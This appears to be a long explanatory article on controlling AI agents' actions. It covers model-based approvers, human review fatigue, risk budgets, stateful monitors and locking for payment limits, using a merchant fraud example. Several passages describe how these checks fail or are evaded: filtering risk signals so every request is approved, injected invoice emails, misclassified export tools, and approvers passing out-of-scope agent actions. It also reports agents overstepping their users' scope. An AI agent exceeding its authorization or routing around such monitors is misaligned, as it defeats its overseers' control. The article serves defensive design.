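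A trained model can use information that a formula leaves out, such as what the user asked for. Coding agents already use models to approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For most other actions, a model makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

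The approver model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain injected text. As a result, the approver can't see where a value came from. In the merchant's case, it could detect that the request didn't include the new account number, but it couldn't trace the number to the email.

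In Anthropic's tests, the approver missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar approver called Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach.

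Independent results are much worse. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code routine jobs such as deleting old files, and compared each action with a list of what the job permitted. They then added a sentence stating the request's scope and had each approver judge the recorded actions again.

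| Approver | Test | Bad actions let through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Same | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Same | 80% | 31% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | Same | 20–26% | 3% |
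| Qwen Code | Same | 20% | 2% |

Most of the gap comes from what counts as a bad action. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits, and an approver can't enforce a rule it hasn't been given. The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope unclear, so these rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary work. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier outside test of Claude Code's approver that also found miss rates as high as 81%. In that test, the approver didn't examine 36.8% of actions.

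Stronger models did not fix the problem. Codex let through 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with a stronger approver, and 77 with its usual one. Claude Code let through 1 of 24 instead of 10, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23.

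Stating the scope helped the agents as well as the approvers. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 jobs with the scope included in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, and a merchant would have to write its own. For payments, the most useful statement is "pay only registered accounts", which a fixed rule can enforce without a model. A trained approver is more useful for limits that are hard to list in advance.

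Yang and colleagues also found a flaw in Codex's approver, which let the prospect of limited harm make up for missing permission. The approver rates how well the user authorized an action and, separately, how much harm the action could do. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the approver can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorization from the user. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 described the action as reversible, limited or small. ACP prevents this by rejecting any request without a valid token before the engine computes a score.

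### Who reviews an escalated call

ACP queues an escalated request for a supervisor, so the protection depends on how carefully the supervisor reviews it. The evidence from coding agents is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

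Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

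Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers had none of their own work at stake. A bookkeeper who answers for the company's money might do better. But low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were equally low at the start and end of a session. The 89% applies to commands that look dangerous in themselves. A payment to a new account looks normal, which makes it more like the actions that the approvers missed in Yang and colleagues' tests.

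Other studies suggest why people stop reviewing what agents do. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit instead of growing trust, which is a reason not to widen an agent's permissions on that basis alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effects.

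A prompt that shows the merchant `send_payment` and a long account number has the same defect. A better prompt would show that the supplier's registered account ends in 4471, that this payment would go to one ending in 9038, and that the new number comes from an email.

ACP's default values would also require a merchant that pays 200 invoices a month from a sensitive account to review all 200. The merchant could reduce the number of reviews by lowering the base score for a payment from 35 to 20. A payment made from the office during working hours would then score 35 and go through, while one made outside those hours would score 50 and go to a person. But the false invoice may well arrive during working hours, and the agent would then pay it without review. Reviewers can focus on the right cases only if the score includes the signal that distinguishes them, which here is the unfamiliar account.

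Another way to reduce the burden is to let a model answer the approval prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the same actions still need approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. The other three reached a person.

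This arrangement is now common. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic approval was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by November 2026. If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Bank transfers are also hard to undo, so the same advice makes sense for the merchant's unusual payments.

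### Demanding evidence

The supervisor can tell from a score of 65 that something is unusual, but not what evidence would settle whether to allow the request. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) uses risk to decide which evidence an action needs. Its system describes risk along six dimensions, including how severe the consequences are, how far they spread and whether anyone can reverse them. Rather than adding these up, it uses a policy to turn the action and its risk profile into a list of obligations. Each obligation specifies a condition, the kinds of evidence that count and how recent the evidence must be.

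For a small payment to a known supplier, the merchant's policy might require only a matching entry in the register. For a payment to a new account, it might also require confirmation by phone within the last day, from someone other than the person who entered the account. The check then marks each obligation as satisfied, violated or unknown. An invoice that repeats the new account number ten times still counts as one source. If the policy doesn't accept email as evidence, the obligation stays unknown.

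Five outcomes are possible. The system permits the action if every required obligation is satisfied, and denies it if one is violated. If evidence is missing, it defers the action and asks for that specific evidence. If the missing evidence is a person's approval, it escalates the request. It aborts if it can't finish the evaluation within its limits. A supervisor's approval can't override a different obligation that the evidence contradicts, so approving a payment in a hurry wouldn't release it if the register showed that it wasn't allowed. A permit expires as soon as any of its supporting evidence gets too old.

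He and Yu ran 2,730 trials with a prototype and several alternatives, using simulated infrastructure and planted faults. In the 390 trials of their full system, 120 actions went through and none caused harm. A simpler system that checked a live policy let through as many harmless actions, but it also admitted a harmful one whose supporting evidence came from sources with a shared fault. The trials show that the prototype follows its rules in situations its designers built, but they give little evidence of how often real policies leave out an important obligation.

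The method still requires judgement, as choosing weights does, because someone has to decide which payments need a phone call. He and Yu state that their risk categories are not calibrated probabilities. But a merchant can discuss a rule like "new accounts need a phone call" with its bookkeeper more easily than whether an unfamiliar network deserves 15 points or 20.

### Charging each action to a budget

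Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, returns to a single number but gives it a meaning. The number is a reserve, as in insurance: an amount set aside to cover the extra loss that an action might cause compared with a safe alternative. The system handles each proposal in four steps:

1. It sorts the action into one of seven classes, from reading data to making a commitment to an outside party.
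2. It looks up the safe default for that class. For a large refund, this is a draft for a person to approve. For a payment that also notifies a supplier, it is to hand the matter to a person.
3. It estimates the reserve, including a margin for error.
4. If the reserve fits within what remains of the budget, it deducts the amount and runs the action. Otherwise it carries out the safe default.

If B₀ is the starting budget and c̄₁, c̄₂ and so on are the reserves for the actions approved so far, the amount left is

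B = B₀ − (c̄₁ + c̄₂ + …)

Suppose the merchant sets a weekly risk budget of 1,000, and the system scores a payment to a registered account at 60 and one to a new account at 900. After two ordinary payments, 880 remains, so a payment to a new account is sent to a person for review. But if the false invoice is the first payment of the week, its score is within the budget and the thief gets paid. The budget limits the agent's total risk but doesn't test whether a particular payment is genuine. The system also has to keep track of how much of the budget the agent has used.

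The budget guarantees that total losses will probably stay within total reserves, provided each reserve is likely enough to cover its action's loss. To keep the chance of a shortfall over 100 payments to at most 5%, it is enough for each reserve to have a 99.95% chance of covering its loss, because the chance that any of them falls short is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%. A merchant that sees one fraudulent invoice a year has too little data to estimate reserves that precisely, and criminals can change their methods after the estimate.

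Chen tested the idea in a simulation of five customer-service cases, where wrongly refusing a customer also counted as a loss. The average loss was 302 dollars without control. With a budget of 400, the system released 63% of the agent's authority, measured so that riskier actions count more, and the average loss fell to 52 dollars. At 1,000 it released everything, and the loss was the same as with no control. The change was more abrupt in a database test, where no run carried out a destructive action at a budget of 6,250 but 53.3% did at 6,500. An operator therefore has to know roughly where a small increase in the budget can cause such a jump.

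### When the inputs disappear

All these methods depend on the information that reaches them. Suppose the merchant installs a program between the agent and ACP that forwards only the agent's name and the action, to save space. The payment on Sunday night from an unfamiliar network should score 85. Without the resource, the time and the network, it scores 35, and ACP approves it. The formula is still correct, the software reports no error, and the log shows a valid approval.

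Fernandez calls this deviation collapse and demonstrates it with 20 requests. At first ACP approved six, escalated seven and refused seven. Fernandez calls the share escalated or refused the boundary activation rate (BAR), which was 0.70. A filter then reset every risk signal to its lowest value before the requests reached the engine. All 20 scored zero, ACP approved them all, and the BAR fell to 0. A manager reading the log would see no refusals and might conclude that the agents were behaving well. Someone who knows the formula can produce the same effect deliberately by making requests that each score low.

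One safeguard is to withhold approval when a value is missing, as He and Yu's system does when an obligation lacks evidence. This catches missing fields but not false values that look harmless, like those in Fernandez's test.

Fernandez's answer is to monitor the rate itself. Over the last N decisions,

BAR = (number escalated + number refused) / N

The monitor raises alerts but never changes a decision. It raises an alert if the rate falls below 0.10, and an earlier one if the rate drops sharply from the older half of the window to the newer half. (Fernandez gives the default for a sharp drop as 0.10 in one place and 0.15 in another.)

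To test it, Fernandez sent five batches of 20 requests and filtered a growing share of each, from none in the first batch to all in the last. With a window of 40, the early alert came at the second batch, when the rate for the newer half had fallen by 0.25. The low-rate alert came only at the fifth. Fernandez also calculates that if only 5% of requests still lead to an escalation or a refusal, the low-rate alert has a 95% chance of coming within one window. That figure includes windows with exactly four such decisions, which are at the 0.10 threshold, not below it. Without them, the chance is 86%.

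These tests started from a refusal rate of 0.70, far higher than many real systems would have. In the sample from OpenAI, the automatic reviewer refused about 1% of the actions it examined, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.10 would sound the alarm almost constantly. A lower threshold would need a much longer window. At a 1% refusal rate, 40 decisions in a row will include no refusals about two-thirds of the time, even when everything works. The chance of seeing no refusals drops below 5% only after about 300 decisions.

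A low rate can also mean that the requests carried little risk. If the merchant's agent spends a week reading public price lists, ACP should approve everything. To distinguish this from a broken filter, Fernandez proposes sending the engine copies of real requests, altered to have riskier actions, circumstances or histories. In the test, ACP refused all 60 copies, which showed that the engine could still refuse. But the copies went straight to the engine, so they didn't reveal that the filter was still hiding the risk in every real request. To find that fault, the merchant would have to send a harmless test payment through the whole route, starting where the agent makes its call, and confirm that it arrives with its resource, time and network intact.

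## What an evaluator without memory cannot enforce

A risk score can't enforce some rules even when it receives every signal intact. Suppose the merchant lets the agent pay out at most 5,000 euros a day, and the agent proposes twelve payments of 420 euros to the same registered supplier. The first eleven total 4,620 euros, and the check should refuse the twelfth because it would raise the total to 5,040. But the twelfth call names the same account and amount as the first, and a stateless evaluator can't distinguish them because it decides from the current request and a fixed policy alone.

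The general argument is short:

1. A stateless evaluator gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request.
2. Some policies require different answers to the same request, depending on what happened earlier.
3. So no stateless evaluator can enforce those policies exactly.

Better scoring doesn't let an evaluator without memory enforce a daily payment limit exactly, because any formula that adds points to the day's twelfth payment adds the same points to an identical first payment. The evaluator could stay within the limit by refusing every payment, but then the suppliers wouldn't get paid. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove a version of this for checks that compare the current action with a fixed list. For some policies, no such check can both block every forbidden sequence and allow every action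 that is harmless on its own.

One action can fall under both kinds of rule. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team whose agents transfer credits. An evaluator can enforce a cap of 10 credits per transfer using only the amount in the request, but to enforce a daily budget for the whole team, it also needs the total the team has already spent that day.

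### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Permitted actions can also do harm together without being repeated. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, considers an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. Both permissions are useful and neither call breaks a rule, but a read followed by an email can send a confidential document to someone outside the company. A check on the email alone would have to recognise the document in the text, which the model may have summarised or reworded.

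Zhu and Wang's example involves an agent that is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed build, record a review, and direct customer traffic to the selected build. The policy forbids sending customers to a build that nobody has reviewed. Here are a permitted run and a forbidden one:

- select the unreviewed build → record the review → direct traffic to it
- select the unreviewed build → direct traffic to it

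Both runs end with the same call, so a check that compares only that call with a list has to allow it in both or refuse it in both. A check that inspects the final state can detect the problem, but by then customers are already using the build.

Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of workflows, in which one workflow is legitimate and the other drifts from the approved task. They then ran several kinds of check on the drifting ones.

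| Check | Information it uses | Runs that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | The current action | 33 of 48 |
| List for each goal | The action and the goal's resources | 33 of 48 |
| Declared purpose | The action and its stated purpose | 33 of 48 |
| History-aware check | Past actions and the planned ones | 0 of 48 |

Adding resources or a stated purpose let the check refuse five more runs, but the number that reached a forbidden state did not fall. This result shows that extra detail about the current step is a poor substitute for a record of earlier steps. The workflows were designed to include violations of this kind, so the figure of 33 does not measure how often real agents commit them.

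### How much a monitor has to remember

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin (2012) summarises these policies as safety properties. Whether a run complies with such a policy depends only on its sequence of actions, and a run that complies at the end also complied at every earlier point. Rules that depend on history can be safety properties.

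Schneider specified such policies with security automata. Each state of an automaton accepts certain actions and determines which state follows each one. The monitor moves from state to state as the program acts, and stops the program if it attempts an action that the current state doesn't accept.

The rule about confidential documents needs only two states. In the starting state, the agent may send external email. Reading a confidential document moves the automaton to the other state, which accepts no external email. The daily limit needs a state for every possible total from 0 to 5,000 euros, or 500,001 states if the monitor counts in cents. A stateless evaluator is an automaton with a single state, so it accepts the same actions no matter what the agent has already done.

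In 2004, Philip Fong studied how much a monitor can enforce if it remembers only the unordered set of actions it has already allowed. A monitor with this "shallow history" can't enforce every policy that a full security automaton can, but it can enforce several that organisations use. One example is the Chinese Wall rule, under which a consultant who has read one client's files may not read a competitor's.

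Shallow history would also be enough for the confidential documents and for the two deployment runs above, since only one of those runs includes a review. It would fail if the agent selected another unreviewed build after the review, because the set would still contain one kind of selection and one review, as in the permitted run. The monitor would then need the order of the actions. To enforce the daily limit, it would need amounts, because adding a second identical payment to a set leaves the set unchanged.

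A monitor cannot enforce some rules however much it remembers. It cannot enforce "every genuine invoice must eventually be paid," because there is no moment at which the agent has definitely broken that rule, and blocking an action doesn't pay an invoice. It also cannot enforce strict confidentiality, because whether an email reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which the monitor can't observe in a single run. It can enforce a cruder rule that forbids all external email after the agent reads confidential data, but that rule blocks harmless messages too.

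Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), keeps two records for each session, outside the model. One is the set of action types the agent has used, which APC checks against a list of forbidden pairs. The pairs have no order, so an agent that has emailed a customer can't read a confidential document later in the session, even though the email could not have contained anything from the document. The other record is an ordered history, which APC checks against longer forbidden sequences. With this history, APC can catch a confidential read followed by a write and then an internal message, even if no two of those actions are a forbidden pair.

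### ACP's counting rules

ACP uses its memory mainly to count. Three rules add points to a request's risk score, and a cooldown can block the agent altogether.

| Rule | What ACP counts | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid repetition | Requests by this agent for this action on this resource in the last 60 seconds | More than 10 | 20 points |
| Repeated pattern | The same requests in the last 5 minutes | At least 3 | 15 points |
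| Past refusals | All refusals of this agent in the last 24 hours | At least 3 | 15 points |
| Cooldown | All refusals of this agent in the last 10 minutes | 3 | Every request blocked for 5 minutes |

Fernandez tested these rules with 500 identical transfers by one agent. Each scored 35 before any history, just inside the range that ACP approves. A stateless version used the same formula and thresholds but received zero for every count, so it approved all 500. The full version approved 2, escalated 8, refused 3 and blocked 487. The counting rules produce these numbers directly:

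| Requests | Score | Decision | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Approve | 2 |
| 3–10 | 35 + 15 = 50 | Escalate | 8 |
| 11–13 | 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 | Refuse | 3 |
| 14–500 | Not scored | Blocked by the cooldown | 487 |

The test recorded each request before scoring it, so the count for the third request included that request. ACP's specification says to score each request before recording it. In that order, by the same arithmetic, ACP would approve 3 requests, escalate 8, refuse 3 and block 486.

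The result was almost certain in advance, because the stateless version was the same program without its memory. Fernandez also chose the workload to bring out the difference. All 500 requests had the same timestamp, so no count expired and the cooldown never ended. The account was labelled public, which added no points. With a "sensitive" label, each transfer would have scored 50 and the stateless version would have escalated all 500. It would still have treated the first and last requests alike, but no money would have moved without review.

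A legitimate payroll run that pays 40 employees from one company account within a minute would trigger the same rules. ACP counts by agent, action and resource, and the resource here is the company's account, so payments to different employees count together. With the counting order used in the test, two payments would go through, eight would wait for a supervisor, three would be refused and 27 blocked. Fernandez advises operators to match the repeated-pattern threshold to the bursts that their legitimate agents produce. A payroll agent would therefore need its own settings, and rules like these generally cause some false refusals.

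An agent cannot easily avoid the cooldown by mixing in harmless requests or by waiting. In another test, an agent alternated forbidden transfers with harmless reads. Approved reads did not reset the count of refusals, so after three refusals and two approvals ACP blocked the remaining 495 requests, including the reads. Refusals also affect decisions after the cooldown ends. In a prompt injection test, an agent's refused transfers still added 15 points to the score of each action it took an hour later. ACP had earlier scored a system audit at 60 and sent it to a person, but now scored it at 75 and refused it.

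Fernandez also compared ACP with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine that evaluates requests against written rules. An agent requested ten identical transfers, with ACP's repetition thresholds set lower than usual. ACP approved two, escalated one, refused three and blocked four. OPA, with a policy that used only the current request, allowed all ten. When the test program supplied a count of earlier requests with each call, OPA refused correctly once the count reached the limit.

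OPA can apply the rule if another system keeps the count. ACP's decision function also stores nothing between calls and looks up its counts in a separate ledger. Fernandez claims that ACP has an advantage because the protocol specifies how each decision changes the ledger, whereas a company using OPA has to build that part itself. This is convenient, but ACP still depends on a ledger that handles simultaneous requests correctly.

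### Four ways to avoid keeping a record

**One option is to pass the history in with the request.** The OPA test showed that this works, and the evaluator can stay stateless. The twelfth payment request now differs from the first because it includes a running total of 4,620 euros. But something outside the evaluator has to keep that total, and it can't be the agent, since an injected email could lead the model to report a total of zero. Peng also points out that a policy engine that receives the total as an ordinary value has no control over the records behind it, and another payment may change them before this one goes through. In Peng's system, the service that carries out the payments also supplies the total, so that the decision and the payment can be protected together.

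The token could include a signed budget of 5,000 euros. As with AIP's spending ceiling, the agent can't raise the budget, but someone still has to add up the payments. A tool could return a new token with a smaller balance after each payment, but it would have to remember that the old token is no longer valid. Alternatively, the merchant could issue eleven single-use tokens for 420 euros each, which caps the total at 4,620 euros without any adding up. But the tool still needs its list of used tokens, and the merchant has to remember how many it has issued that day.

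One safeguard is never to let one agent hold two permissions that are dangerous together. If one agent reads confidential documents and another sends external email, neither can do both, and the check on each call needs no memory. AGENTCAP's rule against forbidden combinations has a similar aim, but it relies on a record of the tokens an agent already holds. The separation also has to cover messages between agents, because the agent that reads the documents could pass a summary to the one that sends email. APC deals with this by carrying one record of past actions along the whole chain of agents, but that requires memory.

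Separation does not help enforce the daily limit, which involves a single permission used twelve times. It also does not stop a false account number from passing between the merchant's email and payment agents.

**The issuer can make each permission so narrow that no sequence of actions does harm.** This is the best of the four options when the job is fully known in advance. The merchant could permit payment of eleven particular invoices, each with its account and amount, and the agent could pay them in any order. The bank would still need enough memory to recognise a repeated invoice, but payment services often have that already. In the deployment example, the permission could name one reviewed build. The issuer could grant it only after the review, so the issuer, rather than the check, would need the history.

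Showing that a set of permissions is harmless in every combination also takes a lot of work. The AgentDojo benchmark has 32 office tools, which make 496 pairs, not counting longer sequences. Muruaga sorts the tools into eight action types, which reduces the number of pairs to 28. Narrow permissions also work poorly when an agent has to change its plan mid-task, as CaMeL showed when it failed every AgentDyn task.

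### Someone has to name the forbidden sequences

A record of past requests helps only if the evaluator has rules for what to check in it. ACP records requests, but its rules check only for repetition and refusals. If an agent reads one confidential file and sends one external email, and each call scores below 40, the history makes no difference and ACP allows both calls.

APC can stop that sequence because somebody has listed the pair. Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome, provided that every such outcome needs at least one listed pair, the list stays fixed during the session, and the system checks actions one at a time. The first condition matters most. Muruaga tested the rules directly on InjecAgent's 544 data-stealing cases, without a model that might have resisted the attack. No attack succeeded with the complete list, but 39.9% did with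 one pair removed.

In Muruaga's method, the person writing the list sorts the tools into action types, names the outcomes to prevent, works out the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each, and calculates what share of the outcomes the list covers. In the domains tested, three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences were enough by this measure. But the measure doesn't account for outcomes that nobody thought of. The list for AgentDojo's office tasks had full coverage, yet four attacks that deleted files succeeded because the list did not forbid deleting after reading.

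How tools are classified matters as much as the list. On the ASB benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past the complete list because they used two kinds of data-export tool that the classifier had labeled "write". If the classifier had labeled these tools "send externally", a pair already on the list would have blocked the attacks.

Rules that forbid pairs of action types are also too coarse for the merchant's main problem. A rule against reading email and then paying would block the fraudulent payment along with every genuine one. APC allows a session's declared purpose to lift a forbidden pair, but lifting this one would let the fraudulent payment through too. The coarseness also hinders ordinary work. In 949 AgentDojo runs with injections present, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of their users' tasks with all of APC's checks on, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person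 granted approvals.

Zhu and Wang ask for a fuller specification and get a stronger check in return. The user, or a service the user trusts, approves a contract that sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the resources available and any obligations, such as a review. From then on, authorization works in two stages:

1. Whenever the agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must submit every sequence of actions that could follow. A checker accepts the subgoal only if all of them stay within what the contract and the parent goal still allow.
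2. Just before each action takes effect, the system checks it again against the current subgoal. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed in the meantime, the agent needs a new authorization.

In the deployment example, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review. The checker rejects the new goal before the agent tries to redirect any traffic. Across the 48 pairs of workflows, the full system stopped every drifted version and completed every legitimate one. The simpler history-aware check, which relied on a record of actions alone, let 11 drifted runs finish. None of the 11 reached a forbidden state, but five used resources beyond the task, five relied on out-of-date authorization, and one combined subtasks without the required evidence.

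Listing every possible continuation soon becomes impractical. Two independent subtasks of five steps each can interleave in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, and three such subtasks in 756,756. The prototype accepts at most 256 sequences for a goal and blocks anything larger. Zhu and Wang also don't try to derive the contract from the user's words. A model may draft it, but it takes effect only after the user or the trusted service approves it, and the system can't check whether the approved contract is sensible.

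The merchant may need only a few rules of this kind. One could forbid payments to an account for a day after it is added to the supplier register, and another could require a phone call before the first payment to any account. The merchant's records already show that the packaging supplier's new account has never received a payment, but the check doesn't use those records unless there is a rule about first payments.

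## The costs of remembering past requests

A rule such as "pay out at most 5,000 euros a day" is only as reliable as the record of past payments. That record has to stay correct when several payments arrive at once and be available whenever a bill falls due. Both requirements add overhead. The system can also count the wrong things or penalize an agent for too long after a mistake.

### Two payments and one budget

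Suppose the merchant has already paid out 4,900 euros today, so 100 euros remain. Two copies of the invoice agent are working through a backlog, and each proposes a payment of 80 euros at the same moment.

| Step | Event | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check on payment A reads that 100 euros remain | 100 |
| 2 | The check on payment B reads the same figure | 100 |
| 3 | A passes, and the bank sends 80 euros | 20 |
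| 4 | B passes, because its check read 100, and the bank sends another 80 | −60 |

Each check applied the rule correctly to the figure it had read, but B's figure was out of date by the time the money left. The record may stay wrong afterwards. If each copy subtracts 80 from the 100 it read and writes back the result, the record shows 20 euros remaining even though the merchant is 60 euros over the limit.

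A system can act on an approval after the facts behind it have changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and Peng calls it stale authorization.

*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that if a system decides in one step and acts in another, no policy can guarantee that every action is still permissible when it takes effect, because something can change the state in between. The remedy is to decide and act in a single indivisible step, which a database transaction or a lock can provide. The proof assumes that other processes can change the state at the worst possible moment and that the check can't hold them back. The problem doesn't arise if the merchant has one agent that makes one payment at a time and nobody else draws on the budget.

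### Locking only what a rule depends on

The simplest remedy is one lock for everything. The system takes the lock, checks a payment, makes it, updates the record and releases the lock before checking the next one. This is correct, but it is slow when many agents share the system, because a refund for one team has to wait for an unrelated purchase by another.

A programmer can instead write the spending rule into the database transaction that makes the payment, so that only payments touching the same records wait for each other. This also enforces the rule correctly, but changing the rule then means changing the code that moves money.

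Peng's system, MasuGate, keeps the rules in separate policy files and uses them to determine what to lock. The developer of each tool declares which facts a rule may read and which facts an action changes, under labels such as `team-budget:research`. For each request, MasuGate locks the labels involved, evaluates the rule, carries out the action, updates the record and releases the locks. The labels matter because two transfers can conflict without touching the same account. If one takes money from Alice's account and the other from Bob's, but both draw on one team budget, ordinary conflict detection on the accounts misses the conflict.

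Peng tested this with 256 competing transfers and a budget that had room for 50. A plain check followed by a payment let through about 79 on average. Cedar, a common type of policy engine, received the budget figure with each request and let through about 81. The single lock, the handwritten transaction and MasuGate each let through exactly 50. Cedar's result comes from how it was given the budget figure, not from a flaw in Cedar.

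The next test measured speed, with 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the protected work was almost instant, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second and the single lock about 102. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the single lock fell to 52.7. The handwritten transactions were about as fast as MasuGate, so the argument for choosing MasuGate over them is about maintenance. Five rule changes required editing 22 lines either way, but with MasuGate 18 of those lines were policy text and only four were trusted code.

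The most informative comparison came from a simulated purchasing department. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit tracks each agent's daily costs with its own counter, which checks and charges in one step, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. For team budgets and stock, Peng connected the toolkit's decisions to a separate database, and an average of 12.6 of its 71.6 purchases relied on outdated facts. MasuGate completed 70.6 purchases, all of them valid. The toolkit's success therefore depended on whether the check and the charge happened together.

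These workloads were scripted, without a language model, and Peng deliberately set a high rate of conflict, so they don't show how often real agents conflict. The guarantee also covers only changes that go through MasuGate, so a transfer the merchant's bookkeeper makes by hand isn't recorded. Peng leaves payments through an outside bank to future work.

### Reserving money before spending it

When the bank is a separate system, the merchant can set the money aside first. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, specifies such a procedure in an Internet-Draft that is still work in progress. A shared store computes

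remaining = total − consumed − reserved

With a daily limit of 5,000 euros, the 4,200-euro invoice changes the record like this:

| Moment | Consumed | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| The store accepts the request | 0 | 4,200 | 800 |
| Just before the runtime contacts the bank | 4,200 | 0 | 800 |
| The bank confirms, or never replies | 4,200 | 0 | 800 |

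A second payment of 1,000 euros fails at any point after the first row, because only 800 remain. The store makes each change as one indivisible step, so two requests can't reserve the same money.

The last row covers the case in which the connection drops after the runtime has sent the payment, so the bank may or may not have paid. Schrock keeps the amount charged to the budget, since restoring it could let the agent pay twice. The store returns the money to the budget only if it can prove that the runtime never contacted the bank. After a timeout, the agent must ask about the original payment instead of trying again under a new identifier. The store refuses an identifier it has already recorded, but it treats two payments of the same invoice under different identifiers as separate bills unless the merchant adds a rule against that.

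Schrock also treats delegation as spending. When a supervisor passes part of its budget to a worker, its own budget immediately shrinks by that amount. This prevents the workers' budgets from adding up to more than the supervisor's original budget, which can happen in AGENTCAP.

Reservations also help when a payment has to wait for a person. Fernandez points out that a supervisor's approval takes effect in the state that exists when the supervisor answers, so the system has to evaluate the request again at that point. But a second evaluation can waste the approval, if another payment has used up the budget in the meantime. Peng compared four ways of handling a one-second wait, with 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget:

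| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Approved payment still within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one lock on everything | 0 of 16 | Yes |
| Release the lock and check again afterwards | 16 of 16 | No |
| Keep a lock on this budget only | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Reserve the amount | 16 of 16 | Yes |

MasuGate refused the competing payment immediately when it used a reservation, but took about a second when it locked the budget. Preserving approvals slowed other work more under heavy load. With 64 clients and 64 teams, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the second when MasuGate used reservations, compared with 18.0% when it checked again afterwards and lost every approval.

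Real approvals take hours, and the reserved money is unavailable during that time. If it takes all morning for someone to phone the supplier about the fraudulent 4,200-euro invoice, the merchant has only 800 euros for genuine bills until then. Schrock requires a deadline after which an unused reservation can lapse. A short deadline frees the money sooner but gives the approver less time.

### When the facts change after approval

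A reservation protects only the budget. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment to the supplier's registered account at 10:00. At 10:20 the supplier phones to say that criminals have taken over that account, and the merchant removes it from the register. At 10:30 the runtime still makes the payment, because the approval is valid and the money is set aside.

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, add a drift check for such cases. Their system is for agents that manage computer infrastructure, but it carries over to payments:

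1. When the system approves an action, it issues a signed certificate. This contains the exact action, a hash of the evidence behind the approval, the policy version and an expiry time.
2. A broker, the only component with the credentials to act, verifies the certificate.
3. Immediately before acting, the broker reads the live state and compares it with the evidence. It refuses if the two differ by more than the policy allows.

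In He and Yu's example, an agent has permission to add a firewall rule, and the broker aborts if someone has changed the firewall's settings since the approval. In the merchant's case, the evidence would include the supplier's register entry, so the 10:30 payment would fail.

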